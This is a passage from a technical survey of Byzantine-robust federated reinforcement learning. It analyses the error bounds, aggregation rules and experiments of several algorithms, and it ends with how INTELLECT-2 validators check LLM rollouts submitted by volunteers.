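Ordinary neural networks fail this condition. In a network with the common ReLU activation, doubling the weights and bias feeding into a unit and halving the weights leaving it doesn't change any output. Moving the parameters in that direction has no effect on the policy, so μ would have to be zero. The table of scores also fails, despite being perfectly expressive, because adding the same number to every score in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. Policies also tend to lose sensitivity as they become certain of the best action, which training usually aims for.

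*Smoothness* requires that the length of ∇ log π(a | s) be at most G and that this vector change gradually as the parameters change. In a neural network, the derivatives for one layer scale with the weights in the others, so no single limit holds for all parameter values unless the designer restricts the weights. Ganesh and colleagues cite Gaussian policies whose mean is a clipped linear function of the parameters as one family that meets both the sensitivity and smoothness conditions.

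The theorem also assumes that gradient estimates have bounded variance and that all agents have identical environments. Its step size depends on G/μ, which an operator would rarely know. The full bound on the number of trajectories contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁸, which is 10¹⁶ at γ = 0.99, and halving μ multiplies one part of the bound by eight. The proof seems to drop a power of μ, and correcting this would raise the multiplier to sixteen. The theorem is therefore useful for seeing how the required number of trajectories scales with N and f, but not for planning a training run.

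### How the rate depends on the declared budget

Under these conditions, the final policy comes within ε of the best return, plus the fixed error from limited expressiveness, after a number of trajectories per agent of order

(1/ε²) · log(1/ε) · (1/N + λ² log N)

If λ is of order f/N, this becomes (1/(Nε²)) · (1 + f²/N), ignoring logarithms. Tolerating adversaries therefore multiplies the bound by 1 + f²/N. Dividing N by this factor gives the size of an undefended, all-honest federation with the same guarantee.

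| f, with N = 100 | 1 + f²/N | Equivalent honest federation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 agents |
| 10 | 2 | 50 agents |
| 30 | 10 | 10 agents |
| 49 | 25 | 4 agents |

The speedup stays linear as long as f is no larger than about √N, which is 10 per cent of the agents when N = 100 but only 1 per cent when N = 10,000. If the share of adversaries stays fixed at α, the equivalent federation can never exceed 1/α² agents, the same limit as for FedPG-BR. ByzPG avoids this limit but only guarantees reaching a stationary point.

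The factors in the table also hold only for an aggregation rule with λ² of order f²/N². With the trimmed mean and the improved constant from *Fixing by Mixing*, λ² is of order f/N, so the factor grows roughly as 1 + 3f when f is a small share of N. At f = 10 it is about 43 instead of 2. With the geometric median or Krum, the λ² term doesn't shrink as N grows, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any benefit from collaboration.

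Ganesh and colleagues introduce f as the number of adversarial agents, but they note in an appendix that an operator who doesn't know this number can declare an upper limit instead. The guarantee then scales with the declared limit, so an operator who declares 30 adversaries among 100 agents gets the factor of 10 even if every agent is honest. The actual loss in a run without adversaries may be much smaller. The geometric median and coordinate-wise median need no declared limit, but their λ in the table is at least 2 even at f = 0, so using them doesn't restore the linear speedup in the guarantee.

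Chen and colleagues distinguish the declared number of adversaries, f, from the actual number, a. They prove that any rule robust to f adversaries has a worst-case squared error of at least f/(N − a − f) times the variance of the honest vectors, and that one rule comes within a constant factor of this bound. For N = 100 and f = 30, the minimum is 0.75 times the variance with 30 actual adversaries and 0.43 times with none, so more than half of this minimum remains when no one attacks. Declaring too few adversaries is worse, because the error can then be arbitrarily large.

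Ganesh and colleagues call their rate optimal, but their evidence is indirect. They cite a lower bound for distributed gradient descent on linear functions and say only that they believe it carries over to their setting. Maity and Mitra have since proved a lower bound for reinforcement learning itself, although for learning action values. It also contains an error proportional to α that shrinks only with the number of samples per agent. Maity and Mitra describe their method as the first in federated reinforcement learning to combine linear speedup with an adversarial error that vanishes as data accumulate. The 2024 bound of Ganesh and colleagues already had that form, apart from the fixed error from limited expressiveness, so the claim is more accurate for methods that learn action values than for the whole field.

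### Tests with three adversaries in ten

In their main experiments, Ganesh and colleagues train ten agents, three of them adversarial, on two balancing tasks, Cart Pole and Inverted Pendulum. The adversaries add random noise to their gradients, reverse them, or act at random while collecting trajectories. The researchers test each attack against eight systems: Res-NHARPG with each of the six rules, the same algorithm with plain averaging, and a basic policy gradient with plain averaging. They run each combination five times.

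On Cart Pole, all six robust rules reached the maximum score of 500 within 1,000 trajectories under every attack, at slightly different speeds. On Inverted Pendulum, which was harder, the two systems with plain averaging did worst, and some robust rules also fell short of the maximum of 1,000. Ganesh and colleagues don't name those rules in their discussion, but they report that minimum diameter averaging reached the maximum in every test. It also has the smallest λ for ten agents and f = 3, and at that size a server has only 120 groups to compare. Random actions were the hardest attack for the robust rules, because an agent that acts at random still computes a genuine gradient from its experience, and that gradient may not look unusual.

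A second set of experiments used four harder simulated robots (Half Cheetah, Hopper, Walker and a double pendulum). The only defence tested was minimum diameter averaging, and the only attack was random noise, which is among the easiest to filter out. On the double pendulum, the defended system's highest score exceeded 9,000, while both systems with plain averaging stayed below 500. Peak scores overstate how well a system usually performs if its results fluctuate. In a separate comparison with Fed-ADMM, a federated method designed to reduce communication, the defended system scored above 4,000 on the double pendulum and Fed-ADMM scored 90. Their scores on Hopper were much closer, at just over 400 for the defended system and 350 for Fed-ADMM.

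All of these runs include adversaries, so they measure neither the clean cost nor, in general, the attack loss. Cart Pole is a partial exception because the defended systems reached the maximum score under attack, so a clean run could not have ended higher. With ten agents and f = 3, the theoretical factor is 1.9, and a clean comparison could have shown whether defended agents need nearly twice the experience in practice. Clean runs of all eight systems on the two main tasks would have added 80 runs to the existing 240.

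The attacks are also fixed rather than adaptive. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* defeated FedPG-BR with an attack that maximises the angle between the server's update before and after the attack. Res-NHARPG normalises every update, which fixes its length but still lets adversaries influence its direction, and therefore this angle.

### Agents in different environments

Ganesh and colleagues leave differences between the agents' environments to future work. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) allows such differences but assumes there are no adversaries. It proves that plain averaging converges towards the best return, with a speedup that is linear apart from smaller terms. An error remains that depends on how much the environments differ and on the bias in the agents' gradients.

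Adversaries add another error that training cannot remove. *Fixing by Mixing* cites a lower bound for general smooth objectives. If the squared distance between honest agents' gradients and their mean averages G², no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient norm below the order of (f/N) · G². Larger batches don't help, because G² measures differences between the agents' objectives, not noise. Even with a policy family that meets every condition above, the guaranteed return would therefore fall short of the optimum by a margin that grows with the number of adversaries and the differences between honest agents.

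## Robust learning of action values

Policy-gradient methods guarantee a near-optimal policy only under conditions that ordinary neural networks do not meet. Learning action values does not require those conditions when the environment is small enough for a table with one entry per state-action pair. Each exact application of the Bellman equation brings the table closer to the optimal values, Q⋆, so learning cannot stall on a plateau. A sufficiently accurate table gives a near-optimal policy.

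*Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) introduced Robust Fed-Q, in which every agent can sample every state-action pair at every step, which usually requires a simulator. A month later, Maity and Mitra's *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* presented Robust Async-Fed-Q, in which an agent observes one pair at a time, as it would in a real environment. In both algorithms, all N agents act in copies of the same environment.

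The agents in Robust Async-Fed-Q collect their data with fixed policies rather than the policy they are learning, so an attack on the table of action values can't steer honest agents into useless parts of the environment, as it can when they all follow the shared policy. The drawback is that the agents don't concentrate on the states that matter most to a good policy.

### One epoch

Training consists of epochs, and the server changes the table once in each:

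1. The server sends the current table to every agent, and it stays frozen for the whole epoch.
2. Each agent takes H steps. Every visit to a pair yields one sample of the Bellman target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), computed from the frozen table. The agent averages its samples for each pair.
3. The agents send these averages, and the server combines the N reports on each pair with a robust rule.
4. The server moves each entry of the table a fraction η of the way towards the combined value.

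Suppose γ = 0.9 and an action earns a reward of 1, then leads to state A with probability 0.7 or to state B with probability 0.3. In the frozen table, the best action is worth 10 in A and 20 in B. Each sample of the target is either 1 + 9 = 10 or 1 + 18 = 19, and the true target is 12.7. An agent that reaches A three times and B once reports 12.25. Suppose the server combines all the reports into 12.6. If the old entry is 8 and η is 0.5, the new entry is 10.3.

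### Why averaging first leaves a liar less room

A single sample in this example has a standard deviation of about 4.1, so if agents reported after one visit, a false report several units from the truth would be hard to distinguish from an honest one. Averaging 100 visits reduces the standard deviation of honest reports to 0.41, and the adversaries' influence on a robust rule falls in proportion.

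Colluding adversaries can push every update in the same direction, so many small updates do not have the same effect as one update from a large batch. Suppose they can raise every combined target by 1 per cent of a standard deviation. With one visit per report, this adds 0.041 to each target, and the table's values settle about 0.041/(1 − γ) = 0.41 too high, however long training runs. With 100 visits per report, the standard deviation is a tenth as large, so the values settle only 0.041 too high.

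Most federated Q-learning methods instead let each agent update its own copy of the table many times between messages, and the copies drift apart. Suppose an action always leads to state C, which offers a reward of 10 but which the shared table values at 0. An agent that visits C early in the epoch might raise its own value for C to 8, and would then compute a target of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for the action that leads there. An agent that has not yet visited C still computes 0. Both agents are honest and the environment is deterministic, but their reports differ by 7.2, and a false report anywhere between them could go undetected. The copies can diverge further if agents make more local updates. With a frozen table, both agents report 0, and C's higher value raises the value of the preceding action in the next epoch.

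Robust Async-Fed-Q makes only one update per epoch, but its updates are accurate enough that it needs few epochs. With γ = 0.9 and η = 1, the initial error shrinks by at least 10 per cent per epoch, so 44 epochs reduce it a hundredfold. In the theorem, the number of epochs grows only with the logarithm of the product of N and the number of samples per agent. Maity and Mitra contrast this with earlier asynchronous methods, whose communication grows in proportion to either N or the number of samples per agent. When they increased the number of epochs with the total number of samples fixed, the error fell until about 40 epochs and then rose, because each epoch had too few samples.

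### Two rules for combining the reports

Robust Fed-Q uses the *median of means*. Like ByzPG's bucketing, it averages reports in groups, then takes the median of the group averages for each state-action pair. One adversary can spoil only one group, so Maity and Mitra use at least eight groups per declared adversary. With 1 per cent declared adversaries, a group can't have more than about 12 members. Adding agents increases the number of groups without making them larger, so the group averages stay noisy. Their spread is proportional to √α, where α is the declared fraction of adversaries, and so is the adversaries' contribution to the error bound.

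Robust Async-Fed-Q replaces this rule with a trimmed mean from *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019). The server splits the agents at random into two halves, sorts the first half's reports and takes a lower and an upper limit from them. It then moves any of the second half's reports that lie outside the limits to the nearer limit, rather than discarding them as the usual trimmed mean would, and averages that half. If the limits are 12 and 13 and the second half reports 12.5, 12.9, 11.8 and 1,000, the server averages 12.5, 12.9, 12 and 13, which gives 12.6.

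The share of reports beyond each limit is

c = 8α + 24 · ln(4/δ)/N

where α is the declared share of adversaries and δ is the probability of failure that the server tolerates for one pair. More reports lie beyond each limit than there are adversaries, so adversaries can't push either limit outside the range of the honest reports. No entry in the table can then exceed the largest possible return, even if an adversary reports a trillion. When the honest reports have no heavy tails, the adversaries' influence is proportional to α√ln(1/α), which is 0.02 for α = 1 per cent. The corresponding figure for the median of means, √α, is 0.1.

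Both rules tolerate fewer adversaries than the papers' general statements suggest. The two limits cross unless c is below one half, which requires α to be below 1/16 (6.25 per cent), although the theorem allows any share below half. Robust Fed-Q has the same maximum, because its analysis requires at least two agents per group. The second term of c also rules out small federations. With a declared share of 1 per cent and a δ of one in a million, the limits cross unless there are at least about 870 agents, although the theorem's condition requires only 32. Smaller constants might work in practice, but the proof would have to justify them.

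### The error bound and rarely visited pairs

Let T be the number of samples that each agent collects over the whole of training, and let p be the probability that a step lands on the least visited pair. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the discount factor, Maity and Mitra bound the largest error in the table by

1/√(pNT) + α/√(pT)

The first term is ordinary sampling noise, and the second is the error the adversaries add. Both shrink as the agents collect more data, so the adversaries cause no permanent error.

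The factor p appears because the bound covers the worst entry in the table, and an agent collects only about pT samples of its rarest pair. p is at most one divided by the number of pairs, which it reaches when agents visit all pairs equally often. With 2,400 pairs, both terms are therefore at least 49 times as large as they would be if every step sampled the same pair. p is far smaller still if an agent reaches some pair only through a long, unlikely sequence of steps.

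The omitted factors matter for planning. One is 1/(1 − γ)^(5/2), which is about 316 at γ = 0.9 and 100,000 at γ = 0.99. The theorem also requires every honest agent to visit every pair many times in each epoch. With 2,400 equally visited pairs, 3,200 agents and 120 epochs, this takes more than a billion samples per agent.

### How many agents are worth having

The two terms are equal when 1/√N = α, or N = 1/α². With 1 per cent adversaries, this is 10,000 agents. The next table gives the bounds in units of 1/√T and leaves out p, so the bound for a lone agent is 1.

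| Agents | No adversaries declared | Robust Async-Fed-Q, α = 1% | Robust Fed-Q, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.200 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.103 |

Beyond 10,000 agents, adding more can at most halve the bound for Robust Async-Fed-Q. More data per agent still helps, because both terms shrink with T. For Robust Fed-Q, the two terms are already equal at 1/α, or 100 agents. With 5 per cent adversaries, the terms for Robust Async-Fed-Q are equal at 400 agents instead of 10,000.

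These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates because they omit logarithms and unknown constants. With 64 pairs, a million samples per agent and an overall failure probability of 5 per cent, including the logarithms raises the 1 per cent crossover from 10,000 to about 45,000 agents, and the constants could change it again. The 1/α² dependence is more reliable, and it also appears in the policy-gradient bound of Ganesh and colleagues.

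When α = 0, only the 1/√(NT) term remains, which gives the full linear speedup in order of magnitude. But α is the declared share, as in the trimmed-mean guarantee of Lugosi and Mendelson, so a federation that declares 1 per cent of its agents adversarial gets only the guarantee in the table's 1 per cent column, even if all its agents are honest.

### Two worlds that look the same

No cleverer algorithm could remove the α/√T term. Maity and Mitra prove this by constructing two worlds that adversaries can make indistinguishable.

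The trick is easiest to see when every agent sends either 0 or 1. Suppose 1,000 agents are honest and 100 are adversarial. In world A, half the honest agents and all the adversaries send 1. In world B, 60 per cent of the honest agents send 1 and all the adversaries send 0.

| | Honest 0s | Honest 1s | Adversaries send | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 500 | 500 | 100 ones | 500 zeros, 600 ones |
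| World B | 400 | 600 | 100 zeros | 500 zeros, 600 ones |

The server receives the same messages in both worlds, so it cannot determine whether the honest share of ones is 50 or 60 per cent. Adversaries can make two worlds indistinguishable in this way whenever the probability of each event under the honest messages differs between the worlds by at most α/(1 − α). Here α is 1/11, so the limit is 0.1, which equals the difference between the two worlds.

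The two worlds in the proof each have a single state and a single action, and differ only in their mean reward. Every agent sends all T of its rewards, which have a standard deviation R. More rewards make two different means easier to tell apart, so the difference that adversaries can hide shrinks as T grows, but it is always at least 2αR/√T. The value of the action is the mean reward divided by 1 − γ, so any value the server chooses is wrong by at least αR/((1 − γ)√T) in one of the two worlds. Maity and Mitra state that an error this large occurs with a probability of at least one quarter, but their argument gives one half, because the messages have identical distributions in the two worlds.

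The server in this construction sees every reward, so more detailed reports from the agents would not help. Adding agents would not help either, because the lower bound does not depend on N, the number of agents. A second construction adds an uninformative action, and the agents take the informative one with probability p. Only about pT steps then provide information, so pT replaces T in the lower bound. An appendix proves this version, although the main text still calls it a conjecture.

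The upper and lower bounds depend on α, p and T in the same way, up to logarithmic factors. Their dependence on γ differs by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)^(3/2), which is about 32 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.99. A better analysis could reduce the upper bound, or harder examples could raise the lower one.

### What clipping does to honest reports

The trimmed mean changes honest reports even when nobody attacks. With 1,600 agents, a declared share of 1 per cent and a δ of one in a million, c is about 0.31. The server then moves the lowest and highest 31 per cent of reports to the limits, which changes more than 60 per cent of honest reports in a run without attackers.

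If honest reports follow a bell curve, a standard large-sample calculation gives this method an error about 15 per cent larger than that of the plain mean, so agents would need about a third more samples to make up the difference. The loss is modest even though only half the agents are averaged, because the limits carry information from the other half.

Skewed reports are a greater problem. Suppose one sample in twenty gives 10 and the rest give 0, so the true mean is 0.5. If each agent reports a single sample, about 95 per cent of the reports are 0. With a declared share of 1 per cent, at least 8 per cent of reports lie beyond each limit, so in a large federation both limits are 0 and the server's estimate is also 0. Adding honest agents does not correct this error. If each agent first averages 100 samples, the reports cluster nearly symmetrically around 0.5 and clipping causes little error.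 Long epochs therefore help preserve honest agents' rare experiences, as well as exposing dishonest agents.

### Tests on four small environments

The most informative experiments use Gymnasium, a standard collection of test environments. CliffWalking is a grid with a heavy penalty for stepping off a cliff, FrozenLake is a slippery grid, Taxi involves collecting and delivering a passenger, and Blackjack is the card game. Maity and Mitra ran each setting 20 times, with γ = 0.9, 120 epochs and noise added to the rewards. Adversaries sent either −1,000,000 or 1,000,000 for each state-action pair, whichever did more immediate damage. The declared share of adversaries stayed at 1 per cent in every run, including runs without adversaries. The table gives the largest error in the final action values with 3,200 agents.

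| Environment | No adversaries | 1% adversaries | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 0.19 | 0.25 | 32% |
| FrozenLake | 0.11 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Taxi | 0.23 | 0.31 | 35% |
| Blackjack | 0.153 | 0.173 | 13% |

Thirty-two adversaries among 3,200 agents noticeably raised the error but did not ruin the learned action values. Both columns report results for Robust Async-Fed-Q, so the increase measures the harm done by the attack, not the error the defence adds when no one attacks.

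The Taxi row is less reliable than the others because the paper's Taxi figures contradict one another. With 1,600 agents, one passage gives an error of about 0.30 with 0.25 per cent adversaries, while another gives 0.51 with none. The first passage also gives an error of 0.22 for 4,800 agents and puts the lowest error near 3,200, but the paper's separate results for 3,200 agents start at 0.23 without adversaries and rise as adversaries are added.

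Larger federations generally did better. With 0.25 per cent adversaries, going from 1,600 to 4,800 agents roughly halved the error in CliffWalking, from 0.26 to 0.13, and in FrozenLake, from 0.21 to 0.10. In Blackjack, the error fell from 0.190 to 0.158 at 2,400 agents and then stopped falling. Adversaries are an unlikely cause of that plateau, because the bound predicts that, at this share of adversaries, adding agents helps until there are 160,000. Clipping might contribute, because each agent reported only one sample per state-action pair per epoch, so the reports weren't made more symmetric by averaging. The experiments don't test the prediction that adding agents eventually stops helping, because even with 1 per cent adversaries, the largest federation was less than half the size at which the bound predicts this would happen.

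They also don't measure how well the resulting policies perform. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.11 guarantees only that the loss in return is at most 2 × 0.11/0.1 = 2.2. Since no policy in FrozenLake can earn more than 1, this bound allows the policy to be anything from perfect to useless.

### The missing comparison with plain averaging

In a separate set of experiments, Maity and Mitra did test plain averaging without adversaries. They replaced the trimmed mean with the ordinary mean in an artificial environment with 100 states and 50 actions, and left everything else unchanged. They write that the run without adversaries "still converges", but they don't state its final error or compare it with that of the robust run. The experiment therefore shows that both systems learn, but not whether the trimmed mean increases the error when no one attacks. When 0.1 per cent of the agents were adversarial,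 or two in 2,000, plain averaging produced a useless table, whereas the robust system's error stayed around 0.01 even with 1 per cent.

They also compared four attacks on the robust system, with five adversaries among 2,000 agents. In three, the adversaries sent extreme values: a constant −1,000,000, the honest mean multiplied by −10, or whichever of ±1,000,000 did more immediate damage. In the fourth, the adversaries sent the honest mean plus one standard deviation. The results were almost indistinguishable, which is unsurprising. Clipping turns any extreme value into one of the two limits, so the first three attacks differ mainly in direction. The fourth is too weak to test a defence with so few adversaries, because it would move even a plain average by only 0.0025 standard deviations, about a ninth of that average's sampling error.

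Another figure includes shares of 10 and 20 per cent, and Maity and Mitra report that the robust system remained stable. But at 10 per cent the printed formula puts the lower limit above the 80th percentile of the reports and the upper limit below the 20th, so the program presumably used smaller constants than the proof.

The simulation of Robust Fed-Q has the same problem. It used a grid with 10 states and 5 actions, and 10 per cent of the agents added 10,000 to every report. The error fell as the federation grew from 50 to 1,000 agents. But with 1,000 agents, the printed formula gives 1,449 groups, more than the number of agents. Even with no adversaries, the theorem would apply at these settings only with about 1,300 agents or more. The attack was also easy to resist. Rewards were at most 1 and γ was 0.5, so no true value could exceed 2, while the same attack by just 1 per cent of the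 agents would push a plain average about 200 too high. Maity and Mitra report results for plain averaging only under attack.

### When each agent sees only part of the environment

Some agents cannot reach every state-action pair, such as a warehouse robot that never leaves one floor. Maity and Mitra extend Robust Async-Fed-Q to this case by having the server combine reports on each pair only from agents that can reach it. The error bound keeps its form, but N becomes the number of agents that can reach the least-covered pair, and p becomes the lowest probability with which any agent visits a pair it can reach. If only fifty of a thousand agents can reach a crucial state, the thousand therefore give no more protection than fifty would.

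The limit on adversaries must hold for each pair separately. Suppose ten of 500 agents, or 2 per cent, are adversaries, and 100 agents cover each pair. If all ten adversaries cover the same pair, they send 10 per cent of its reports, above the ceiling of 6.25 per cent. An attacker who can choose which agents to compromise would look for such a pair. The algorithm also takes the list of agents covering each pair as given. If agents declared their own coverage, an adversary could claim to cover every pair and send false reports on those with the fewest honest agents.

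In the experiments, errors fell as more agents covered each pair, with or without adversaries. The groups ranged from 50 to 400 agents, all smaller than the proof's constants require.

### Samples from one continuous trajectory

The main theorem assumes that an agent's samples are independent, but consecutive steps of a real trajectory are not. A robot in one room will probably be in the same room a moment later, so ten observations in a row may contain little more information than one. Maity and Mitra therefore analyse a version in which each agent keeps only every τ-th step, which makes the samples approximately independent. The gap τ has to be several times the mixing time, which is roughly how long the environment takes to forget where the agent started. Both terms of the error bound grow by a factor of √τ.

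The test used a ring of six states with two actions and 1,600 agents, 0.25 per cent of them adversarial. The mixing time was 4 steps, and the theory called for keeping one sample every τ = 140 steps. When every version kept 2,880 samples per agent, thinning reduced the error slightly, from 0.0441 with consecutive steps to 0.0373 with τ = 140. Independent samples gave an error of 0.0362. However, collecting the thinned samples took 140 times as many steps as collecting consecutive ones.

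With the number of steps fixed at 8,400 per agent, thinning was ruinous:

| Gap between kept steps | Samples kept | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,400 | 0.0215 |
| 4 | 2,100 | 0.0565 |
| 7 | 1,200 | 0.268 |
| 10 | 840 | 1.396 |
| 140 | 60 | 4.982 |

With the prescribed gap between kept steps, each agent kept only two samples per epoch to cover 12 state-action pairs, so at least ten pairs had no samples. An honest agent reports 0 for a pair it has not sampled, and the server treats that 0 as a real estimate. Most of the values honest agents reported were therefore zeros based on no data, which probably did more damage than the loss of data. Letting agents mark a pair as unseen would avoid this. In this test, keeping every step would have worked best, although the proof does not cover that choice.

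### Beyond tables and identical environments

Neither algorithm applies directly to the neural networks that most reinforcement learning uses. Cart Pole has only four measurements, but dividing each into 20 intervals gives 160,000 states and, with two actions, 320,000 state-action pairs. Sampling the rarest pairs would take an enormous number of steps. A drone that steers by camera images has far too many possible states for any table. A network shares parameters among states, so the server could no longer check each entry separately, and a false report about one state could change the values of others. Maity and Mitra leave this case to future work.

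They also leave out differences between the agents' environments, which averaging before aggregation can't remove. Suppose the true target for a pair is 12 in half of the honest agents' environments and 14 in the other half. An adversary who always reports 14 can't be told apart from an honest agent, however much data the others collect.

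## Checking experience when agents send data instead of updates

Instead of computing gradients themselves, agents can send the server their experience, or a summary of it, and leave the learning to the server. Each report then includes the state and action it describes and the number of observations it is based on. Gradients from honest agents may differ because the agents visited different states, but if their environments are identical, their reports on the same action in the same state differ only by chance.

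The drawback is a loss of privacy, especially when agents send raw trajectories. Summaries reveal less, but if a hospital has tried a treatment only once for a given patient state, the average it reports is that one patient's outcome.

### Averaging batches of unequal size

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, have each agent report two numbers for every state-action pair: the number of visits n and the average observed target, which is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. An adversarial agent can lie about both. Their estimator, COW (clique-overweight), works in three steps:

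1. It draws an interval around each agent's average, σ√(2 ln(2N/δ)/n) wide on each side, where σ measures the spread of single observations and δ is the tolerated probability of failure.
2. It finds the largest group of agents whose intervals all share a point. Honest intervals very probably all contain the true mean, so honest agents belong together.
3. It averages that group, weighting each agent by its number of visits, but caps the weights at the (2f + 1)-th largest number of visits reported.

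Suppose there are five agents, f = 1, and the true mean is 12. With σ about 3 and δ = 0.05, each interval extends 10/√n on both sides.

| Agent | Visits reported | Average reported | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 12.1 | 11.6 to 12.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 11.8 | 10.8 to 12.8 |
| 3 | 100 | 12.4 | 11.4 to 13.4 |
| 4 | 25 | 11.0 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| 5 (adversarial) | 10,000 | 12.5 | 12.4 to 12.6 |

All five intervals contain 12.5, so the group includes the adversary. Weighting by reported visits would give 12.47, almost exactly what the adversary sent. Capping visits at the third-largest number, 100, lowers the result to 12.13. If the adversary had reported an average of 20, its interval would not have overlapped any of the others, and the result would have been 12.02.

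Exaggerating the number of visits doesn't help the adversary much, because it narrows the interval. A claim of only 100 visits with an average of 13.5 would also be accepted and would move the result to 12.36. An earlier version, Weighted-Clique (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), applied the cap before drawing the intervals, so an agent that claimed a huge batch still got a wide interval.

When every agent has the same number of visits, the cap has no effect, and in a run without attackers COW returns the plain average with probability at least 1 − δ, much as FedPG-BR does with a correct σ. When the numbers differ, the cap can increase the error. If agent 5 honestly reported 10,000 visits, the cap would discard most of their weight, and the typical error would be almost four times that of the plain average over all visits.

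No estimator can avoid some loss of this kind. Suppose one honest agent and one adversary each report a million visits, with averages of 12.0 and 12.2, and the other three agents have 100 visits each. The average of those 300 visits has a standard error of about 0.17, which is too large to show which of the two is lying. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that no estimator can guarantee an error below the order of 1/√M, where M is the total number of visits in the N − 2f smallest honest batches.

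COW still uses large batches better than a trimmed mean that counts every agent equally. For example, if ten of 100 agents are adversarial, and 30 of the 100 have 10,000 visits each while the rest have one, the trimmed mean's error is about 0.2σ and COW's is at most about 0.01σ, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Exploring with optimistic values

The online algorithm, Byzan-UCBVI, uses COW to explore an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. It works backwards from the last step. The server sends the agents its estimated values for the following step, the agents use them to compute their averages, and the server uses COW to combine these averages. The server then adds COW's error bound to each action value as a bonus.

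The bonus makes little-tried actions look attractive, so agents try them. It also covers the largest error that adversaries within the declared budget can cause, so with high probability the server never underestimates a good action. This stops an adversary from making a good action look so bad that honest agents never try it again.

All honest agents run the same policy, so they visit each state-action pair a similar number of times, which limits how much data the cap discards. However, the proof guarantees that their counts are within a factor of two of one another only after many visits. With 100 agents, a million episodes, 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, each agent must visit a pair about 11,000 times before the guarantee holds.

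The guarantee bounds regret, the total return that honest agents lose during training because their policies are not optimal. Averaged over honest agents and K episodes, the loss per episode is of order

H²S√A · (1/√(NK) + α/√K)

ignoring logarithms. Both terms vanish as K grows, so a policy picked at random from the K episodes is near-optimal on average. The theorem allows slightly less than a third of the agents to be adversarial. Its dependence on N and α is the same as in Maity and Mitra's bound for Q-learning, and adding agents again stops helping much beyond 1/α² of them.

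At α = 0 only the 1/√(NK) term remains, which is a full linear speedup. But α is the declared share of adversarial agents, and the bonus grows with it even if every agent is honest. With 100 agents and a declared share of 10 per cent, the bonus is about five times as large as with none declared. Since the bonus shrinks as 1/√n, an action needs about 25 times as many visits before its bonus falls to the same level. The averages may be as accurate as without a defence, but honest agents spend longer trying inferior actions. Chen and colleagues ran no experiments, so nobody has measured how much return is lost.

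Agents synchronise only when one of them has doubled its visits to some state-action pair at some step since the last synchronisation. In the example with 10 states, this rule allows each agent about 4,000 synchronisation requests in a million episodes. The server enforces the same limit, since an adversary could otherwise demand a synchronisation in every episode. Ten adversaries could still force up to about 40,000 synchronisations. Each synchronisation takes five exchanges, in which every agent sends 200 averages and 200 visit counts.

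Chen and colleagues write that sending summaries preserves privacy, but they give no formal privacy guarantee. The protection depends on the server following the protocol. A server that broke the protocol could send a value of 1 for one state and 0 for all others, and the change in an agent's averages would show how often each action had led to that state.

### Learning cautiously from old records

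A hospital consortium may be limited to existing records, unable to try new treatments. Overestimating a treatment is then dangerous, because no further trials will expose the error. For this case Chen and colleagues designed Byzan-PEVI, which subtracts COW's error bound instead of adding it. If fewer than 2f + 1 agents have data on a state-action pair, the algorithm assigns that pair a value of zero.

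The guarantee compares the learned policy with any fixed policy, including the best one. If all agents have K trajectories and cover each pair equally often, the shortfall is at most of order

H·p₀ + H²√(κS) · (1/√(NK) + α/√K)

again ignoring logarithms. Here κ is large when the records rarely cover situations that the comparison policy often meets, and p₀ is the expected number of steps per episode at which that policy uses a pair too few honest agents have recorded. Uneven coverage adds a further factor. The theorem requires α < 1/3.

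More records per agent reduce the second term but not the first, and the declared budget f affects p₀. With 20 hospitals and f = 3, at least seven must have used a treatment in a given state before the algorithm will include it as an option there. If only six have, the learned policy excludes the treatment in that state however well it works, even when all 20 hospitals are honest. With f = 0, one hospital's records would be enough.

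The server benefits from knowing who sent each record. In *Corruption-robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) study an adversary who can alter a share β of individual records anywhere in the data. They prove that a worst-case shortfall proportional to dβ is unavoidable in environments described by d features. But when all the false records come from a few agents, larger batches from the honest agents make the false ones easier to detect, and the adversarial term shrinks as K grows. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the data don't cover the whole environment, no algorithm can adapt to an unknown β, so in their setting someone has to set a limit on β in advance.

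### Rollouts from strangers' computers

Training language models by reinforcement learning allows a stronger check. The policy is the model, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a trajectory is a complete answer, called a rollout. Anyone with the model's weights can run the model over a submitted answer again, whereas nobody can replay a robot's drive through a corridor. A trusted validator can therefore test each rollout individually, without needing most contributors to be honest.

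Many systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times and a program scores the answers. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and eight of 12 are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of about +0.71 and the wrong ones about −1.41. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training reinforces everything in a correct answer, including text that isn't part of the solution.

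Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on rollouts from volunteers' computers. The company Prime Intellect ran the training cluster and the validators. Contributors downloaded the current weights, generated answers to mathematics and programming questions, and uploaded them with a proof of the computation. The validators then checked several things:

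- *The model.* The proof has to match the internal values that the validator gets by running the correct weights over the answer.
- *The questions.* A formula based on the contributor's address and the training step determines the questions, so contributors can't choose easy ones.
- *The sampling.* The probabilities of the chosen tokens have to look like the model's own choices, which should expose text from a cheaper model.
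- *The ending.* An answer must reach the maximum length or stop at an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.
- *The reported numbers.* Rewards and advantages must lie within fixed limits.

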